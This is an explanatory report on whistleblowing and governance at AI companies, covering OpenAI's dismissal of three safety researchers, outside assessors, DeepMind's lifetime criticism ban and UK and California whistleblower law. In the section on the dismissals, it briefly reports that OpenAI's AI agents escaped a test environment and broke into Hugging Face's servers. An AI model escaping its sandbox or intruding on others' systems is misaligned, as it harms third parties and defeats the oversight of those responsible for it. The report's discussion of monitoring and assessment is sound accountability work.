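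OpenAI also decides when to publish its S-1. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported on 8 June that the company had confidentially submitted a draft and had made no final decision on timing. SEC staff can comment on the draft privately, but OpenAI must publish it at least 15 days before formally marketing the shares. In autumn 2026, Brockman said he believed OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* adds that the company was seeking about $30 billion from private investors, partly in case the listing was delayed. OpenAI can put off these disclosures while it can raise that much privately.

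### The states that supervise the nonprofit

Delaware and California have more direct authority over OpenAI than the ten states that wrote to the SEC. The company's nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

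Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 after learning that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. She hired outside lawyers and financial advisers and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI changed its plan after the two attorneys general intervened, and in October 2025 Jennings announced that she would not object to the new structure.

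The Markup (2025) reports that Meta, which develops rival AI models, also urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

Several of the commitments Jennings obtained affect who receives information about OpenAI's executives. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all of the business's board meetings as a non-member. He receives everything the business's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety and security. By October 2026, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the board of the business.

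This gives at least one person access to the board's papers without making him responsible for running the business. But Kolter still depends largely on what management sends the directors, which was the old board's problem in 2023. None of the commitments in Jennings's announcement concerns executives' personal investments or gives employees a way to reach Kolter confidentially. OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", though the announcement doesn't say whether dismissing a chief executive would count as one.

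Jennings and Bonta do not have to wait for a stock market listing, because state officials who supervise charities can generally demand records and go to court if insiders misuse charitable assets. Either could ask whether a deal with one of Altman's companies served the nonprofit or mainly enriched him. They would have much less reason to investigate whether he had told two executives different things, unless this had harmed the charity.

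## OpenAI's reporting policy and the dismissal of three safety researchers

State officials can demand OpenAI's records, but they may need an employee to tell them which ones matter. OpenAI strongly encourages employees to raise concerns internally. In October 2024, seven months after announcing its anonymous hotline, it became the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer. The current version of the policy dates from 12 January 2026. Less than nine months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over whom they had talked to and how.

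### What staff can report

Everyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, can report under the policy, and the company sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. The policy's examples include several things an executive might do, such as self-dealing, hiding a relationship, bullying staff or getting around financial controls. An "AI safety concern" is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm someone, for instance because a team skipped some testing before a launch. Lying to directors is not among the examples of misconduct, but OpenAI tells staff who are unsure whether something counts to report it anyway.

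OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, then usually gives the case to its compliance, employee relations or security staff. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". The person who made the report should normally hear back within 30 days.

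A safety concern gets a lighter review than a misconduct report, and OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter as a business decision that management has handled properly, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The outcome may therefore depend on how a report is classified. For example, an engineer's report that an executive misdescribed a safety test should lead to interviews if it is treated as misconduct, but it might go to the executive's own colleagues for an opinion if it is treated as a safety concern.

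Staff can make either kind of report anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify them, and investigators can send them questions through the same system. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. It protects anyone who reasonably believes something is wrong, even if they are mistaken.

### Complaints about a top executive

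OpenAI's policy has no separate route for a complaint about the chief executive. The conflict check might keep the complaint away from his close colleagues, but he has no manager who could agree on an outcome with the investigator. Only the directors could discipline him, and they may never hear of the complaint.

A survey of AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) included a stricter standard, under which the whistleblowing team can itself open investigations of senior management and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI's written policy does not give its compliance team either power.

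Anthropic's published policy is much narrower. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explained that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Complaints about fraud or bullying fall under other policies, which Anthropic had not published. The Information reported that OpenAI's January update had outdone Anthropic, and OpenAI's policy was indeed broader.

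Anthropic is more specific, though, about complaints against senior people. Anonymous reports go through an outside company's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Complaints about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead, so Kaplan would not have handled complaints about himself. But the president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee with a complaint about either Amodei would want a route to the independent directors, and AIWI doesn't describe one.

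Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well its reporting system works, which AIWI called a first among leading AI developers. These reviews could show what happens to people who use the system, which is hard to learn from the policy alone. AIWI cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure exaggerates the danger of reporting internally, since most people start there and a company cannot punish someone for a tip it never learns about. It still justifies asking for numbers on retaliation as well as a promise not to retaliate.

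### Who may hear a concern outside the company

OpenAI lets staff report freely to certain authorities, but these do not include outside safety groups, even those the company has invited in. Giving such a group confidential information without permission could count as misconduct, like a leak to the press. The policy also lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

An appendix on the European Union says that the law there may protect someone who goes to the media or a civil society group, for example after an authority has failed to act in time. The main policy offers no equivalent protection. It also doesn't explain how freely staff can talk to an outside evaluator once they have permission to work with one, which became the central issue in October.

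### How OpenAI came to dismiss the researchers

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the safety nonprofit METR to investigate, and METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to help. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. It reports that Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

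Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies to preserve the written reasoning that lets people check what a model is doing. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a proposal on this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He says he also discussed it with a director and a senior executive. Wang had signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

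On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

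| Question | The researchers' version | OpenAI's version | What is missing in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Korbak? | Managers told him it was the way he communicated with METR | He broke clear policies on sensitive information | Any written reason, or the messages at issue |
| Why Balesni? | He was told he spoke too much to outside safety groups | The same | The same |
| Why Wang? | She was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, through access OpenAI had failed to remove | It had no problem with the access itself | What it did have a problem with |
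| Did using Signal matter? | Korbak and Balesni say managers cited their disappearing messages | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason | Whether OpenAI punished other staff who used it |
| Did they leak secrets? | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they have described | What information, and who received it |
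| Did safety advocacy play a part? | Balesni says they lost their jobs for putting safety first | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Any document or independent witness on the motive |

Korbak's account comes mainly from posts that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted along with OpenAI's statement of 9 October. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said managers had given him no details of what he had said or when, and had put nothing in writing. Balesni claimed that OpenAI dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

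Wang gave the most detailed defence. According to Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the inbox stayed mixed up with her own on her phone. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again. Her emails to IT would support or undermine most of this account, but neither side has published them.

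### Weighing the two versions

OpenAI's case is strongest on the use of Signal. Korbak and Balesni both used the app to talk to someone outside the company, and a policy OpenAI had published nine months earlier made using an unapproved channel misconduct. OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in finding out who had revealed details of an unreleased design to the press. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, many of his former colleagues probably broke the same rule, which raises the question of why OpenAI enforced it against him.

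The deleted messages also make the dispute harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can produce them to show whether the conversations included a leak. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the researchers also denied being The Information's source. These denials are some evidence, but leakers also deny leaking, and The Information has not identified its source.

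Korbak's and Balesni's safety work put them in regular contact with outsiders, so an honest search for a leak would also have led to them. It may look suspicious that all three researchers were outspoken about safety, but comparing them with the other people whom security staff questioned would be more useful. The researchers' explanation would look much more likely if some of those people had used Signal in the same way, had not criticised the company and had kept their jobs. OpenAI has not said how many people it questioned or what happened to them.

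OpenAI has changed its account of the case without making it clearer. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. It then mentioned a further breach of trust, and later a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. As with Thinking Machines and Zoph, publishing the details could bring a defamation suit, and here it might also reveal more about the leaked design. But Korbak's main complaint is that OpenAI did not give him the details, and neither privacy nor the risk of a defamation suit is a good reason to withhold them from him.

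Balesni has allowed for a less sinister explanation. After the *Journal*'s story, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That explanation would fit most of the known facts. OpenAI might have sincerely but mistakenly believed that it had found leakers.

The policy gave the researchers little help. In it, OpenAI promises to handle reports in a way that is fair to "complainants and subjects", but does not promise accused employees a written account of the allegations or an appeal. The security investigators who examined the phones also belong to one of the teams that receive complaints under the policy. An employee who saw colleagues hand over their phones to that team may hesitate to report an executive to it.

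### The letters to OpenAI

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

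A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, so the statement is weak evidence that it agreed. Clear rules on outside contact would have been stronger evidence.

The letter also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is secondhand and he is a party to the dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it on the record. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

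Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. As members of the House minority, the signatories could not issue a subpoena on their own.

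The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute. Citing the *New York Times*, they also wrote in their letter that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar wrote to OpenAI about the incident in the summer, but according to the Democrats' letter, the company did not mention these warnings in its reply of 31 August. If that is right, the employees had used the ordinary internal route, and the members of Congress who were asking about the incident learned of their warnings from a newspaper.

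### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation two years earlier. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever and was on the team working to control very powerful AI.

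The blog post *openai 8 the right to warn* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave that June. In November 2023 he had refused to sign the staff letter calling for the board to resign. He later wrote a memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered terrible, and shared it with the directors after a serious security incident. He says the company reprimanded him for going to the board, then looked for a reason to dismiss him. OpenAI gave a leak as the reason. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, that it contained nothing confidential, and that company norms allowed him to share it. He also says OpenAI told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo.

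An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The two statements contradict each other, and no public document settles which is right. The brainstorming document would show whether it contained secrets, but not why OpenAI acted on it.

Aschenbrenner's account matters more for information about executives than the 2026 case does, because he says OpenAI punished him for informing the directors. Under the 2026 policy, a memo like his would probably count as a good-faith concern. OpenAI's list of places to take a misconduct complaint does not include the board, but the list is only a set of examples, and OpenAI tells staff to use whatever route is most comfortable. The protection would still fail if the company could dismiss the writer for a different breach that it usually overlooks. Confidentiality rules are easy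 to use this way, because almost anyone who works with outside researchers will at some point share a document that a strict reader could object to.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

In September 2026, before the dismissals, Amodei and Altman had each promised to let independent assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, cited two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were negotiating for strict control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

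Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The six members have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. It is bound by its own agreements, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

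METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Assessors in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have less freedom. They carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow assessors to interview staff in private.

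### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, they can see internal material such as training data and unreleased models. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent training run. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire is mainly helping the company's researchers understand what happens inside its models.

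*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Balesni said that in his last week at the company he heard auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it. OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily, however, and thezvi considers all four good choices.

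Under the publication rules, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

### Could an assessor report on an executive?

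Ruth, the head of testing in the earlier example, saw her chief executive's false slides about a safety approval. She might still be at the company, with an assessor working down the corridor.

If the assessor worked on the terms METR has at Anthropic, Ruth could probably show it the slides, since they concern risk and do not come from a lawyer. The assessor could publish a finding that management had misinformed the board about a safety approval, because the finding would concern the company's practices. The company could demand a redaction only if the finding fell into one of the agreed categories.

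Under the terms Apollo has at OpenAI, the company would first have to choose Ruth for an interview. If she then described the slides, the assessor could publish her account only if the company confirmed it or the assessor found other proof. The company would be deciding whether to vouch for an accusation against its own chief executive. The rule has a fair purpose, which is to stop one employee's mistake or grudge from appearing as a finding. But there is often no record of what an executive said in a small meeting, and then the only evidence is the accounts of the people who were there.

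Neither arrangement would do much about conduct unrelated to safety, such as bullying deputies or favouring companies in which the chief executive has invested. If the company's lawyers had already investigated such a complaint, legal privilege would prevent METR from seeing their file, including at Anthropic.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that these examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business or change its management. AI assessors can only investigate and report. Hill added that if a company picks its assessors, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. Her comments appear in a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*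 (2026).

Ruth would also have to decide whether it was safe to talk. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR and then, by his account, dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said after the dismissals that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". A written rule could reduce that fear if it stated which subjects Ruth could discuss with an assessor, which channels she could use, and whether her manager would find out.

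## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. Two researchers who had resigned made this public in October 2026, more than two years after OpenAI and Anthropic began dropping similar terms. British law overrides the ban for some disclosures about wrongdoing, but it gives little protection to an employee who wants to tell the public that an executive has been dishonest.

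### What the contracts say

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed his version of the clause in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement. He later posted it on X, writing that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The *Washington Post* examined a contract in which the ban had no end date, according to a Polish summary of its story, Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had to accept the clause to get their jobs. They therefore gave up the right to criticise Google before they knew what they might want to say. No press account describes a financial penalty like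 OpenAI's threat to vested equity.

It is unclear how many people have the clause. Most of the coverage relies on the *Post*, which interviewed two current employees, one of whom said that some British colleagues had found the same wording in their contracts. Press accounts describe a ban on criticising Google, which would presumably cover publicly saying that one of its executives lies. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the clause an NDA, but it is a non-disparagement clause.

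### How the ban became public

Kirsch says he first objected to the clause internally, in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026, and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left for the same reason on 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026).

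The next day the BBC published an interview with Liguori, which Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military* reprinted. She said that, in principle, her contract barred her from ever criticising Google. Kirsch posted his clause the same day. Both objected to a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses. Google replied that it checks such contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI principles, and that it has dedicated channels for employees' concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

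Liguori defended speaking out partly by saying that "talking about facts is not criticising". That could cover her statement that Google was doing more military work, but it hardly covers her remark that this made her ashamed to work there. Google does not appear to have taken legal action against her or Kirsch.

Her interview prompted current staff to check their contracts. Dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" changed its terms for new hires, removing the part of the ban that continued after employment. The spokesperson did not say when, so it is unclear whether the protest influenced the change.

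New staff still cannot criticise Google while they work there. That is less unusual than a lifetime ban, since English law already requires employees to be loyal to their employer. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that the employees who spoke to the *Post* want Google to remove the clause from those contracts too.

### What section 43J overrides

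Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* applies to any agreement between a worker and an employer, including a settlement in which the worker promises not to sue. It makes a term void "in so far as" the term would prevent a protected disclosure, so the rest of the term can remain in force. The Act also counts people who have left the job as workers. Kirsch's agreement therefore did not need to exempt protected disclosures, because the law exempts them whatever the contract says.

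To count as a protected disclosure under the Act, a report has to meet four tests:

1. The worker discloses information. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that this requires enough factual detail to point to wrongdoing, so "the chief executive is reckless" would not be enough.
2. The worker reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest.
3. The worker reasonably believes that the information tends to show a type of wrongdoing on the Act's list. The list covers crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage and, since April 2026, sexual harassment. It also covers deliberate concealment of any of these.
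4. The worker tells someone the Act allows, and meets the conditions for that recipient.

The worker can be wrong about the facts or the law, as long as their belief was reasonable. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, which could exclude someone who reveals official secrets from a classified project.

A worker can meet the fourth test most easily by reporting to the employer or asking a lawyer for advice, because neither involves further conditions. Workers can also report to regulators that Parliament and ministers have named for particular subjects, but they must reasonably believe that the subject falls within the regulator's remit and that the allegation is substantially true.

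A worker who goes to a newspaper must also believe the allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that going to the press was reasonable in the circumstances. Unless the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious, the worker must also have told the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up.

### A report to a regulator and a story in a newspaper

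Suppose Tessa and Callum work for a London AI company and have both signed a lifetime ban on criticizing it. Tessa finds logs suggesting that her team trained a model on hospital records without a legal basis, and that an executive knew. She sends the logs to Britain's privacy regulator. Callum hears the chief executive tell a staff meeting that the company has no military contracts. He then finds a lawful military contract signed a month before the meeting, and tells a newspaper about it.

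| Test | Tessa | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, the logs | Yes, what the chief executive said and when the company signed |
| Public interest | Yes, because patients are affected | Probably, because the public has an interest in military AI |
| Listed wrongdoing | Yes, a suspected breach of data protection law | Probably not |
| Recipient | A regulator with the right remit | A newspaper, with several extra conditions |
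| Effect on the ban | Void as far as it would prevent this report | Probably still in force |

Tessa doesn't have to complain to her employer first. Even if the hospital turns out to have given valid permission, the law protects her as long as her suspicion was reasonable. Section 43J overrides her confidentiality agreement to the same extent, so she can hand over the logs.

Callum has better evidence of dishonesty, because he can compare the chief executive's words with a date on a contract. But misleading staff about a lawful deal is not normally a crime. His lawyer could argue that it breached a legal obligation, since English employment contracts contain an unwritten duty not to destroy the trust between employer and employee. That argument might succeed if the lie was serious enough. Callum would then have to meet the conditions for going to a newspaper, and he had not raised the matter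 with his employer or a regulator.

A real complaint at Google partly resembles Callum's. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, writes that senior managers insisted the company would not sign the deal, and that it signed anyway. He does not claim that the managers were lying. They may have believed what they said and then lost the argument. He paraphrases private conversations and tells readers to discount his descriptions because they cannot check them. He seems to have worked in California, where section 43J does not apply. A colleague in London who published the same account would have struggled to show that it revealed any wrongdoing on the Act's list, although it bears directly on whether staff can rely on what executives tell them.

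### Whether an unenforceable ban does harm

The clause can intimidate employees even if nobody at Google meant it to. One DeepMind employee thought intimidation was the purpose, telling the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, since companies often reuse old contract wording without much thought. Google could argue that the clause does little harm, because the law already overrides it for serious wrongdoing and a company that sued a former researcher for warning the public about AI would attract terrible publicity.

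Callum's case shows that at least part of the ban may be enforceable. Former OpenAI employees could argue that they had received nothing new for signing. DeepMind staff who accepted the ban when they took the job would find that harder to argue, because they got the job in exchange.

Even a ban that a court would certainly reject can be expensive to challenge. Suppose Tessa has left her company and thinks there is a 5% chance that it would sue her over her report. If it did, she thinks she would have a 20% chance of losing, perhaps because the judge found her suspicion unreasonable. Losing would cost her £250,000 in damages and legal fees. Winning would still cost her £30,000, because English courts rarely make the losing side repay every pound the winner spent. Her expected cost is:

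5% × (20% × £250,000 + 80% × £30,000) = £3,700

Even if she were certain to win, her expected cost would be 5% × £30,000, or £1,500. These sums are small beside a researcher's salary, but she would bear all the cost while the patients got most of the benefit of her report. She would also have a one in 100 chance of losing £250,000, which might frighten her much more than the expected cost suggests.

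There is less evidence about how many people the DeepMind clause has silenced. Employees told the BBC that staff were afraid to discuss AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) attributes almost the same sentence to a post by Kirsch. Kirsch may have been quoting the BBC, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence.

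Some staff apparently discovered the clause only after Liguori's interview, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then. Liguori said people feared retaliation and damage to their careers, which they might fear even without the clause. The possibility of losing their jobs probably deters current employees more than the clause does. The lifetime ban matters more to former employees, because Google can no longer dismiss them. The protest may also have made the clause a stronger deterrent, since many more employees now know about it.

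Section 43J gives employers little reason to correct their contracts. It makes an overbroad term ineffective but does not punish a company for using one, and a British employer that leaves out the exemption benefits if employees believe what the contract says. In the United States, by contrast, the SEC penalised KBR in 2015 over the wording of its confidentiality agreements.

### What Google's promise is worth

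Google says it has always encouraged open discussion of safety and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders. Its promise not to enforce the clause against staff who leave has some value. If the promise reduced Tessa's estimate of the chance of a lawsuit from 5% to 1%, her expected cost would fall from £3,700 to £740.

Spider's Web points out that promising not to use a term is different from deleting it. The promise may still have some legal force, because English courts can stop a company from going back on a clear assurance that someone has relied on. A former employee who criticised Google after 30 October could cite the executive's words in defence. But the executive gave the assurance internally, so a former employee might have no copy of it. Google's lawyers could also dispute its scope, and The A.V. Club reports only that the company "doesn't plan to" enforce the clause. A company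 can usually withdraw such an assurance for the future by giving reasonable notice, so someone relying on it now can't be sure it will still hold decades later.

A signed amendment would remove most of these doubts. It would stay in force if the executive left, and the employee could keep a copy and show it to a lawyer or journalist. Former OpenAI employees had similar worries in 2024, when Beth Barnes was unsure of the legal status of an email releasing her from her ban. Google could settle the matter with a short letter that removes the post-employment ban and states that nothing in the contract prevents a protected disclosure. Staff would still not be allowed to reveal trade secrets, and Google could still sue a former employee who defamed it.

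The Employment Rights Act 2025 will void terms that stop a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. The rule takes effect in September 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Thompsons Solicitors adds that it will not ban confidentiality clauses entirely. The rule could help a future employee describe an executive's racist or sexist abuse, but it would probably not cover an executive who bullied everyone equally or misled staff about a contract.

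Google has not publicly explained why it changed the terms for new hires but not for existing staff, and it does not appear to have amended the older contracts since.

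## Which disclosures about executives whistleblower laws protect

The British law that overrides part of DeepMind's ban on criticism, like American and EU whistleblower laws, protects only certain people who report certain subjects to certain recipients. The subject is nearly always a breach of the law or a danger to the public, so an employee who saw a chief executive deceive colleagues must connect the deception to one of these to be protected.

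Some of these laws forbid employers from punishing people who report. Others void contract terms that would have kept those people quiet. Current employees usually need both protections, but former employees may need only the second, since the company can no longer dismiss them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main whistleblower section covers very few of their staff. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. Ruth, the head of testing in the earlier examples, clearly qualifies. The definition excludes a finance manager or the chief executive's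 assistant, though either may see far more of how the chief executive behaves. It does not mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who could claim protection.

The first of the two subjects that a covered employee can report is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. Few lies by an executive could be tied to a danger on that scale.

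The other subject, a breach of the Act's own transparency rules, is more useful to someone like Ruth. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance, except one that was reasonable and made in good faith. If the framework says no model will be released without the testing team's approval, and the chief executive releases one anyway, Ruth can report the breach without showing that anybody was in danger.

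It is less clear whether the chief executive's false slides were themselves a breach. The Act does not specify who must receive a false statement, so Ruth's lawyer could argue that a statement to the board counts. The company could answer that the rule covers only statements to outsiders, and that an executive's briefing to directors is internal. Ruth needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a breach, so she might keep her protection even if a court accepted the company's reading.

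Ruth could report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A director probably counts as someone with authority over her, although the Act does not name the board. The Act also does not list journalists or outside assessors, so a researcher at OpenAI who told METR about a danger would need some other protection. The company may not use any rule, policy or contract to prevent a report to a listed recipient, so Ruth's NDA could not stop her from giving the slides to the attorney general.

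The larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This is stronger than OpenAI's general misconduct policy, under which staff "may" notify the board's audit committee.

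The rule would still have caused a problem in 2023, because an anonymous report that Altman had misdescribed a safety review would have gone to every director except Altman, including Brockman, his closest ally on the board. Sutskever kept his memo from both men. The Act also does not say who should investigate an accused chief executive, so compliance staff whose careers depend on that executive could end up doing it.

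An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation, which is easier than proving it was the main reason. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons without her report. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so must consider how the retaliation might frighten other covered employees. If she wins, the court can also order the company to pay her legal fees. The Act's penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

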